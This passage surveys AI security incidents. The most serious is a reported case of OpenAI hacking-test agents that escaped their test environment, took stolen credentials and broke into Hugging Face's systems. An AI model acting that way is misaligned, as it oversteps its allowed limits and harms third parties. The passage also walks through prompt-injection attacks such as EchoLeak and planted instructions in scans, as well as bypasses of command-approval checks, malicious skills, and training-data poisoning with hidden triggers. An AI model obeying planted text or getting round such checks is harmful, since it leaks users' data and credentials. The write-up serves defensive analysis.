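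Customers would have struggled to notice an attack. The altered file was in Google's environment, which they couldn't inspect, and Google's logs didn't record the change. An attacker could also restore the original Code Block, making the console look normal while the replacement file kept running. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google completed the fix about seven months later, in June 2026. Google's own Project Zero allows vendors 90 days. According to The Hacker News, the flaw was not assigned a CVE identifier. Neither company knew of any real attack, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the logs recorded so little.

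The advice to customers was inconsistent. A Google spokesperson said "No customer action is required", according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). But Varonis wrote that it and Google both recommended checking old records for suspicious edits. Both statements make sense if Google meant that customers had nothing to install. But a customer who read only Google's statement would probably not have checked whether anyone had misused the flaw in the months before the fix.

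Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a related problem in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building models and agents. Vertex AI gave each agent broad permissions by default. By taking over one agent, the researchers gained access to both data in the customer's project and restricted source code in one of Google's projects. Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses, which helps customers who read it and reduce the permissions themselves.

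### Poisoned packages

Developers build most AI products from open-source packages, which they install from public indexes such as PyPI, the main one for Python. If an attacker can publish a new version of a popular package, users install the attacker's code, often automatically.

In March 2026, attackers used a stolen PyPI token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM as though they were its maintainer, Berri AI. LiteLLM gives developers a single way to send requests to models from many providers. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, put its downloads at over 95 million a month. Berri AI traced the attack to Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities, according to VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*. A group called TeamPCP had earlier compromised Trivy, which Berri AI ran as part of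 its automatic build process.

According to the security company Integrity360, TeamPCP published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The second version also started the malware whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. As a result, each copy of the malware started more copies, until a computer at the company FutureSearch crashed and its staff looked for the cause. They found the malicious code at 11:48, just over an hour after the first version appeared. If the attackers had stopped at 1.82.7, the discovery might have taken much longer.

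The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings files where developers keep passwords. It could also spread through a company's cluster and install a lasting back door. LiteLLM was a good target because, as OpenSourceMalware explains, companies use it in live AI systems that also have access to cloud accounts and build servers. An installation typically holds a paid access key for every model provider it connects to.

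PyPI removed both versions, and the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) issued an advisory the next day. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents also lists the attack, as *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026). Since the attackers had published two numbered versions, a scanner could easily find affected computers. But removing the package wasn't enough, because anyone who had run either version had to assume that the attackers had their credentials, and replace them all.

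### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 attackers used a malicious dataset to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where users share models and datasets. The platform opens uploaded datasets automatically, for example to read their first rows. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) named two faults in this process. A loader could run code from elsewhere, and text in a dataset's configuration could run as a command. The attackers used these faults to run code on one of the machines that process datasets.

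The attackers turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes further weaknesses. The agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability in JFrog's Artifactory, a program that stored software packages for them. They then found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on the platform. One agent uploaded a data file that referred to files on the disk of Hugging Face's server. Before any attacker's command had run, the server read those files and returned their contents, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, as if they were data.

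Weak separation between Hugging Face's internal systems made the damage much worse once the agents could run commands. The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets. They collected credentials for cloud services, internal networks and code repositories, and downloaded four private repositories. They went from access to a single machine to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours.

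Hugging Face published its first statement on 16 July, within days of detecting the intrusion and before it knew who was responsible. It said it had closed the two code-execution paths, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It was still working out whether the attackers had reached customers' data.

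OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its investigation. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

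OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role in the intrusion on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's statement. In an update a week later, it said that its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly. OpenAI had reported one Artifactory vulnerability to JFrog on 6 July, before the intrusion. It later reported the others that its agents had found, including the one they had used to reach the internet.

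Hugging Face gave more detail on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking tests. The only customer records they had read were technical data about search queries.

In September an independent researcher found that OpenAI's agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to the platform as early as 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the events of that day and had now privately told Hugging Face about the activity the researcher flagged, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

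### Old mistakes with wider effects

Security specialists soon said that the Hugging Face intrusion was less novel than it looked. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the remedies, isolating whatever runs code and monitoring the credentials that machines use, are old. The title of trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* makes the point more bluntly (RCE is remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run code on somebody else's machine). This seems right as an account of the mechanisms, and it applies to the other cases too, since engineers have known for decades that it is dangerous to unpickle messages from untrusted sources or leave a server open.

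Data files that act as programs were a security problem before AI. In the 1990s, Word documents spread viruses through macros, which are small programs stored inside the document. Most people never needed macros, and an office can block them and still read its documents. A model platform, however, is designed to accept large, complicated files from strangers and process them automatically. Hugging Face described its data-processing pipeline as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". Safetensors removes the risk for parameters, but datasets, configuration files and loading scripts each need a separate solution.

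Ordinary build servers hold many credentials, which is why TeamPCP attacked a security scanner that runs on them. AI platforms tend to hold more, because the same system may need access to private training data, rented processors, stored models and several paid model services. A small fault in an AI platform can therefore expose many other systems. The machine that Hugging Face used to preview datasets should have been one of its least sensitive, but the credentials on it gave access to the company's clusters and private code.

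The clearest difference is that damage could travel with a model. Patching a faulty server removes the fault, but if an attacker alters a model's parameters, the alteration remains in every copy that people have downloaded and may persist in models that others have trained from those copies. Companies that trained their models from an altered copy can't repair their products by updating a package and may have to repeat their own training on a clean version. They may not learn that they need to, since a company such as Cursor can launch a product without naming its base model. None of the attacks described here is known to have altered a model in this way. Hugging Face checked and reported on 16 July that it had found no tampering with public models or datasets.

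## Weaknesses in agent applications

An agent's harness is ordinary code, so it can have the same faults as a model development platform. But an agent also acts on what it reads, and much of that text comes from strangers.

### How planted text reaches the model

Like Cursor's agent, other agents work in a loop of tool calls and results. The harness adds each result to a text that begins with the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the tools, and the model rereads the whole text before choosing its next step. After a few dozen rounds, most of the text may be emails, web pages and command output that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

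As David C pointed out, nothing in that text separates instructions from data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction into material the agent will fetch during a normal task. The model reads it along with everything else and may respond with the tool call the attacker wants. The harness then runs the call with the user's permissions. It usually can't detect that the instruction came from a web page, because the call looks just like one the user needed.

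Developers don't always notice which text could carry instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and was renamed in January 2026, runs on users' own computers and is controlled through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes four cases in which outside text reached the model by an unexpected route: the details of a Slack channel, the headers of an error log, the name of a linked resource, and the names of folders. Most programs could reasonably treat these as plain information.

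### Three conditions for theft

A model can follow a planted instruction without leaking any data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can write, and it can send information out. The third condition is easy to overlook, because the stolen text can be included in the web address of an image the agent loads or a link it shows the user.

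A single tool can meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server, a program that connects agents to GitHub, could read public bug reports that anyone can write, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes. More often, users create the combination themselves by connecting tools from several sources, such as one that reads email, one that searches company files and one that fetches web pages. No single toolmaker can fix this combination, even if each tool is safe enough alone.

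Remedies work by removing one of the conditions, or at least weakening it:

| Remedy | Condition it acts on | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep outside emails and web pages away from the agent | Untrusted content | The agent can't help with them |
| Filter incoming text for planted instructions | Untrusted content, in part | Attackers can reword their text |
| Take away access to confidential material while the agent reads strangers' text | Private data | The agent can't do tasks that need both |
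| Remove outside links and images from answers, and block unapproved addresses | Way out | Developers have to find every route |
| Ask the user before the agent sends anything | Way out | Users have to see and understand what it will send |

Willison is suspicious of filters said to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate would be unacceptable in web security. Attackers can try many wordings and need only one that works.

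The three conditions apply only to data theft. Planted text can still cause an agent with no way to send data out to delete files or change the account number on an invoice. This kind of attack requires only that the agent read untrusted content and have a tool that can do damage.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files, internal sites and chat history, and adding what it finds to the text that the model reads. That text could therefore contain both private documents and emails from outsiders. In January 2025 Aim Security, which found the Cursor flaw later that year, worked out how to extract the private data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' account of the attack.

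The attack began with an email to an employee. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions because it never mentioned AI or Copilot, and its instructions read as though they were meant for the employee.

The email then had to enter Copilot's input, which would happen only if Copilot's search ranked the email as relevant to a user's question. The researchers made the email long and divided it into sections on ordinary workplace topics, so that many different questions would retrieve it.

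When the employee later asked Copilot about one of these topics, Copilot fetched the email together with internal material. The planted instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the text it had been given and write it into the web address of an image in its answer.

Copilot normally removed outside links and images before showing an answer. But its formatting language has several ways of writing them, and the filter didn't catch them all, so the image stayed in. The employee's browser tried to load it automatically.

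As a further defence, the Copilot page allowed the browser to load images only from approved addresses, mostly Microsoft's own. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other websites on request. The image's address pointed to this service, which passed the request, including the stolen data, on to the attacker's server. The employee would have seen a broken image at most, and the planted text also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email.

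The filter and the list of approved addresses were standard web defences, and they failed in familiar ways. Ravia considers the underlying problem to be that an email from outside the company could direct the model to use internal data, which is another example of David C's confused deputy.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the vulnerability publicly on 11 June, about five months after the report. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product that the researchers attacked. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the exploit against customers.

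*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar leak in Copilot, discovered in February 2024, before EchoLeak. A planted email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user still had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a CVSS score of 9.3. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both rated it as exploitable without a login or any action by the user. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it as command injection.

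Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping the overlooked forms of links and images from outside material, which leaves fewer ways for data to leak. Microsoft also reportedly let customers exclude outside messages in some contexts, which removes the untrusted content there. Neither change stops the model from following a planted instruction that reaches it. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another information leak in Copilot, also scored 9.3, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a less severe one that required user action. Microsoft described both as command injection, but the entries are too short to show whether the attacks resembled EchoLeak.

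Willison lists more than a dozen similar leaks in chatbots and assistants since April 2023, and found that vendors almost always fixed them by blocking the route by which data left. This is harder when the agent itself can browse the web. In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, an email contained hidden instructions for the agent to search the user's Gmail and visit a web address containing the results. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might not have seen it. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August.

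### Where OpenClaw's faults were

EchoLeak needed the model to follow planted text. To see how many agent vulnerabilities are like this, OpenClaw is a good place to look, because its code is public and many researchers have examined it. Ristig and Hill (2026), in *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*, counted over 255 advisories. By 15 April 2026 there were 470, which Suwansathit and colleagues sorted by the part of the program that was at fault:

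| Part of OpenClaw | Its job | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 121 |
| Messaging connections | Receive messages from apps such as Slack | 119 |
| Command approval | Decides which commands may run | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's choices into actions | 69 |
| Container | Confines the agent's tools | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | Add instructions and code from outside | 28 |
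| Model's context | Holds all the text that the model reads | 11 |
| Other parts | | 6 |

Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concern the text that the model reads. That share doesn't measure the danger of prompt injection, because people write advisories about particular mistakes that can be corrected, not about a model's general tendency to follow planted text. A single injected instruction can also exploit many of the faults that the other advisories describe.

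The total partly reflects how hard people looked for vulnerabilities. AISLE, a company with an AI system that searches code for them, found 15 of the first 73. *OpenClaw's Growth Amid AI Security Slop*, an unofficial summary of a talk by OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, gives a later total of 1,142 and attributes most of them to low-quality AI-generated reports. A less popular agent with ten advisories could easily be less secure than OpenClaw.

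*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such faults "ordinary software faults", but ordinary scanning tools found few of them. The researchers tested two commercial-grade code scanners on the faulty code from 217 OpenClaw advisories. One found 21.7% of the faults and the other 13.8%. Adding rules based on 229 earlier advisories raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. The mistakes therefore recur often enough for rules based on old ones to catch new ones, but scanner makers have to know where agents make them. The improved scanners also raised many false alarms on current code, and rules based on OpenClaw may work less well on other agents.

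### Approval rules that misread commands

Many agents check a command before running it. The check treats the command as text, and the harness then passes it to the shell, a program that interprets commands by its own complicated rules. If the check and the shell interpret the command differently, the shell may do something the check did not approve.

OpenClaw's maintainers patched three such gaps between 22 and 24 February 2026. In one, the rules blocked a sorting program's dangerous option only by its full name, but the program also accepted shortened names. In another, a user could approve a program that contains many smaller programs, including a shell. OpenClaw saved the approval for the whole bundle, so later commands could run through it without further approval. Suwansathit and colleagues concluded that the check has to interpret each command as the shell will, and refuse any command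 it can't interpret, because a longer list of forbidden commands wouldn't solve the problem.

OpenClaw's experience is consistent with CERT/CC's advice to MS-Agent users, but a list of permitted commands helps only if the harness identifies each command correctly. GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026), published in July, describes another case in which the shell changed a command's meaning after OpenClaw had approved it.

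Other agents have the same problem. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI tested 11 open-source agents for coding and computer use and bypassed the command checks of 10. Some agents split commands into parts before checking them, which helped but didn't stop every method. The remaining agent, Continue, evaluates commands in several stages and blocked every bypass Adversa tried. This suggests that developers can make command checks much more effective without waiting for a better model.

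Requiring a person's approval is not an effective safeguard if the person can't see the whole command. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) describes how OpenClaw shortened very long commands on its approval screen but ran them in full. A user could see a harmless beginning and unknowingly approve the rest.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none critical, and that OpenClaw had fixed all those it could act on. Some still arose because what OpenClaw did differed from what it had checked. The auditors also warned that an agent working on a long task could keep using a permission after the user had withdrawn it. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox for untrusted code, which would limit the damage from a mistaken approval.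 But the sandbox was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

### Tools that accept commands from anyone

An agent often uses its tools through a small server that receives requests and carries them out. An MCP server does this for outside tools, and OpenClaw's gateway does it for OpenClaw's components. If the server doesn't check who sent a request, an attacker can use the tools directly without having to manipulate the model.

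According to GitLab's *GHSA-g55j-c2v4-pjcg* (2026), any program on the same computer could change the settings of OpenClaw's gateway without logging in, and use the change to run commands. A server reachable only from its own computer can still be attacked through the user's web browser, though developers sometimes assume it is safe. In a flaw called ClawJacked, a malicious website could repeatedly guess the password of an OpenClaw agent running on a visitor's machine and take it over. Guessing a password doesn't involve the model, although Ristig and Hill present ClawJacked as indirect prompt injection. OpenClaw fixed the flaw on 26 February.

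Many owners also put their agents on the open internet. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (January 2026) reports over 1,800 exposed installations that leaked keys and other sensitive data. *ASTELD* (2026) cites later counts of around 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, including more than 15,000 with a known flaw that let an attacker run code. The others weren't necessarily safe, because an external scan doesn't reveal which tools and accounts an agent has.

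Even a server that requires a login can be compromised if another part of the harness leaks its credentials. An OpenClaw tool let the model choose which gateway to connect to, and OpenClaw sent its access token when it connected. Planted text could direct the model to an attacker's server, which would receive the token. The attacker could then log in to the real gateway and change the rules on which commands needed approval. Suwansathit and colleagues found that three separate fixes were necessary, because each part of the program relied on another to do the checking.

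OpenClaw also had simpler flaws in how it checked senders' identities. Its owner can list the people whose messages the agent should obey. In the connection to Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat app, OpenClaw compared this list with both the sender's permanent account name and their display name, which users can change. If the owner trusted "alice", a colleague could rename himself "alice" and give the agent orders. Thirteen advisories describe the same error in connections to different messaging apps. In the Telegram connection, the developers had an automatic test confirming that the agent accepted senders by username. Since the fix, the test checks that the agent refuses senders identified that way.

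### Browsers that lend out the user's logins

An AI browser contains an agent that can use any website where its user is logged in. Ordinary browsers prevent one website from reading another, so a malicious page can't read a visitor's email. But the agent can move between sites on the user's behalf, and it may carry information from one to another if a page contains instructions to do so.

In March 2026 the security company Zenity disclosed a group of vulnerabilities called PleaseFix, including two attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* explains that both began with text planted in material such as a calendar invitation. The user asked the agent to do something routine, like accepting the invitation. In the first attack, the agent read files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker, while giving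 the user the expected reply. In the second, it used the user's password manager to steal passwords or take over the account. The password manager wasn't at fault, because the requests came from a session that the user had unlocked.

Zenity's Michael Bargury called this "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems", but Perplexity fixed the problem in its browser before Zenity published. His description is compatible with the fix because the attacks needed both a model that followed planted text and a browser that let a calendar task reach private files. Perplexity could stop them by changing the browser's behaviour without fixing the model's.

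Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension has nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, and starts one when the user clicks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found that the extension never checked whether a click was real, so any other browser extension could fake one. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, a fake click for the Gmail task would make it start reading silently. The attack required no planted text, and the model had no reason to refuse because it was doing a task that Anthropic had designed.

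### Skills written by strangers

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with programs, that lets an agent do a new task. The harness adds the instructions to the model's input, and the agent follows them with its full permissions. Installing a skill is therefore like installing a software package, except that part of it is in plain English. An attacker doesn't need to bypass the user's defences, because the user has chosen to trust the skill.

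In February 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. Snyk (2026), a company that sells security scanners, examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skills.sh. Its scanners flagged 534 of them, or 13.4%, for at least one critical problem. Snyk confirmed by hand that 76 skills, about 2% of the total, were malicious. They stole passwords and keys, installed back doors or sent data to the attacker. Eight were still available when Snyk published its findings.

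Snyk found prompt injection in 2.6% of skills on ClawHub, according to its table. The headline of its blog post gives 36% for prompt injection, but that figure covers problems of any kind, such as careless handling of passwords. The post also reports exposed secrets in 10.9% of the skills, the same figure it gives for suspicious downloads. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, the team's research write-up by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reports 0.7% for exposed secrets.

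The count of 76 is more reliable, but probably too low. The researchers manually reviewed skills that their scanners had flagged, so they would have missed any malicious skills the scanners didn't flag. For the same reason, Snyk's claim that its scanners caught 90 to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills doesn't show how many malicious skills the scanners missed. Ristig and Hill report that attackers in one campaign, ClawHavoc, uploaded over 1,100 malicious skills to ClawHub. Several skills from one of these attackers were among the site's most downloaded, so a high download count didn't mean a skill was safe.

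All 76 confirmed skills contained malicious code, and 91% also contained prompt injection. The injected text, such as an instruction to ignore security warnings, can prepare the model to run code it might otherwise refuse. Some skills rely on the user to run the malware. One was presented as a source of financial data, and its instructions to the agent stated that users had to install an extra program first. The agent passed this on, and a user who followed the advice installed malware. OpenClaw's command checks did not apply because the user ran the program outside OpenClaw.

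Reviewing a skill before installing it can also fail, since some skills change later. A skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, downloaded fresh copies of its own instructions every few hours. Whoever controlled the server could have given new instructions to every agent with the skill, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't say that Moltbook misused this.

Skills written without malicious intent can also create a risk. The researchers found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched outside content, such as web pages or social media posts, which is often the skill's purpose. But installing such a skill on an agent that already has private data and a way to send messages adds the last condition needed for data theft, even though there may be no faulty code to report.

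### What a test of the base model would miss

Someone testing a base model can give it documents with planted instructions and count how often it obeys. This is useful because EchoLeak and PleaseFix both depended on a model obeying such instructions. But the count doesn't measure what an attacker could gain. The same model might do little harm in a tool that summarises public web pages but leak confidential contracts in Copilot. A test of the base model couldn't have revealed that a Teams service would forward data to an attacker, since the service wasn't part of the model.

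The test would also miss every attack that bypasses the model. Attackers could exploit ClawJacked, the open gateway settings and the confusion over display names just as easily if the model never followed a planted instruction. OpenClaw's users can choose between models from different companies, but choosing a safer one would not fix any of these faults.

A model's good decisions don't help if the harness mishandles them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a harness that removes the model's refusal and carries out the rest of its reply. A harness might also run a skill's setup program before checking for permission. Since users keep adding tools and skills, even a test of the finished product covers only the combination the testers tried.

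OpenClaw, an agent harness, stored messages from one agent to another as though the user had typed them, because model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and the model. An attacker who had taken control of one agent could therefore give orders to another in the user's name. Even a model that obeyed only its user would have followed those orders, because the harness had labelled them as the user's. OpenClaw fixed this by recording where each message came from and marking those sent by other agents.

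## Weaknesses in domain-specific models

Companies that adapt a model to one field often train it further. Unlike adding a harness, this changes the base model, and it can alter behaviour that they meant to keep. The adapted model also processes field-specific material such as scans and patient records, and may run on specialist software that few outsiders have examined. Most of the evidence on these weaknesses comes from medicine.

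### Refusals that weaken with training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Qi and colleagues warned that further training (fine-tuning) could undo this even if the new data contained nothing harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, refused far fewer harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions. Fine-tuning on maths problems and on general instructions also weakened refusals, so the medical content was probably not the cause. A more likely explanation is that training on thousands of questions that all receive an answer makes a model more ready to answer any request.

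To measure the effect on medical questions, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote 1,100 dangerous requests that sound clinically plausible, on subjects such as covert poisoning, overdoses and drug interactions. They used GPT-5 to judge the answers and had experts check a sample. These are some of their results for small open models:

| Model | Type | Unsafe answers |
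|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Medical | 4.8% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Medical | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Medical | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | Medical | 22.6% |

All the medical versions did worse than the general model from the same family, some only slightly. The developers used different data and methods, so the table can't show how much of each difference comes from the medical material.

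*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test built on Japanese medical conversations, provides a closer comparison of models before and after fine-tuning. II-Medical's developers fine-tuned it from Qwen3, a general model, at two sizes. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one.

The results for UltraMedical conflict. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while three other medical families, including Aloe, were less safe. That study tested models for controlling a robot that attends to patients, and a model that is safe in that role could easily still give dangerous answers about poisons. A hospital would need to test the specific model on the task it plans to use it for.

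Plain requests may also not reveal damage to a model's safety. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a medical version of Llama 2 that still refused all 100 harmful requests made directly. But an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request succeeded 31% of the time.

They then tried to repair the model. They ran harmful and harmless requests through the original Llama 2, averaged its internal activity for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in that activity associated with refusing. Strengthening that direction in one layer of the medical model reduced the attack's success rate to 4%, with no retraining. The repair requires access to both models' parameters, so a company that rents a closed model can't make it itself.

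A domain-specific model may be more useful if it loses some of its refusals. A toxicologist, for example, has good reasons to ask about lethal doses and needs a model that will discuss them. That model would be dangerous in a public chatbot. In either case, the company that did the fine-tuning is usually the one to notify about missing refusals, since the base model's developer may not know the adapted version exists.

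### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds text to a model's training data to influence what the model learns. In January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a study of poisoning in *Nature Medicine*. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by inserting AI-written medical misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm from the resulting models. The usual open-source medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned.

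That share is one part in 100,000, which is still a fair amount of text in a large training set. The largest training set in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contained 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One part in 100,000 of that is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 poisoned documents at the study's average length of 1,680 tokens.

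Souly and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned documents than the NYU team. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. At 1,680 tokens per document, that is 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training set. However, their goal was simpler. They taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise, whereas the NYU team wanted false medical claims in answers to ordinary questions.

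Developers make many domain-specific models by fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples when they increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Small specialist datasets may be harder to poison than is commonly assumed. If an attack takes 250 documents whatever the size of the dataset, an attacker needs as many for a small dataset as for a large one. The poison would also be easier to notice in a small dataset, since 250 documents make up 2.5% of a collection of 10,000. False facts about a rare disease may be easier to plant, however, because there are few true documents to contradict them.

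Specialist datasets may be more exposed to poisoning because staff in many roles can add to them. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) points out that radiology technicians, records staff and research coordinators all contribute data as part of their jobs. Based on 41 earlier studies, it concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Privacy law can make such an attack harder to find because it limits how far records can be compared across patients and hospitals.

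Abtahi and colleagues also describe eight hypothetical attacks. In one, fake patients recite scripted histories to doctors who use an AI note-taker, and the notes later become training data. The estimate that hospitals would commonly take six to twelve months to detect an attack is also hypothetical. The experiments show that poisoning can work, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it to a hospital.

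Because benchmarks may miss a poisoned model, the NYU team built a program that compares medical statements in a model's answers with a database of known relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. A hospital could use such a check without knowing whether or how anyone had poisoned its model.

### Instructions in scans, videos and chats

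A hospital's model may read images from elsewhere, and these can contain an indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking four general-purpose models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. The attacks added an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy, either in the prompt or in the image itself, where it was written in large letters, tiny letters or a colour close to the background.

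| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Attacks on GPT-4o and Reka Core worked about as well with text that a doctor would probably overlook as with large, clear text. Low contrast made the attacks less effective against the Claude models. Neither telling the models to behave ethically nor having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer helped three of the models, but the ethical instruction reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

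Even without an attack, all four models missed many conspicuous cancers, so no hospital should have relied on them alone. An attacker who can write on a scan could also alter the picture itself, but writing a sentence takes much less skill than convincingly removing a tumour, and the same sentence works on many kinds of image. Clusmann and colleagues note that hospitals often receive images from outside radiologists on unprotected discs.

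A later study by some of the same researchers, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), tested four models on 100 video clips of operations and examinations, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left in the patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% on unaltered clips to 50% when misleading text stayed on screen throughout, and GPT-o4-mini-high's fell from 65% to 24%. Text in a single frame reduced accuracy less. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally flagged that the text didn't match the picture, which suggests that a better model could do this reliably.

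Medical advice chatbots face a similar attack. For a study in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers in South Korea wrote 12 scenarios in which a planted instruction pushed a chatbot towards bad advice, such as herbal ingredients for a patient with cancer or a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. Asan Medical Center's *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026) reports that the attacks succeeded in 204 of 216 conversations (94.4%) with three small models. All 12 failed attacks were against Claude 3 Haiku. In each model, more than 80% of the manipulated answers continued to affect the conversation.

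Clusmann and colleagues also tried the pregnancy scenario on stronger models. The attack worked every time on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 80% of the time on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Here the instruction was hidden in the patient-side interface, so a real attacker would first have to tamper with the patient's browser or the website. They think a malicious browser extension would be enough.

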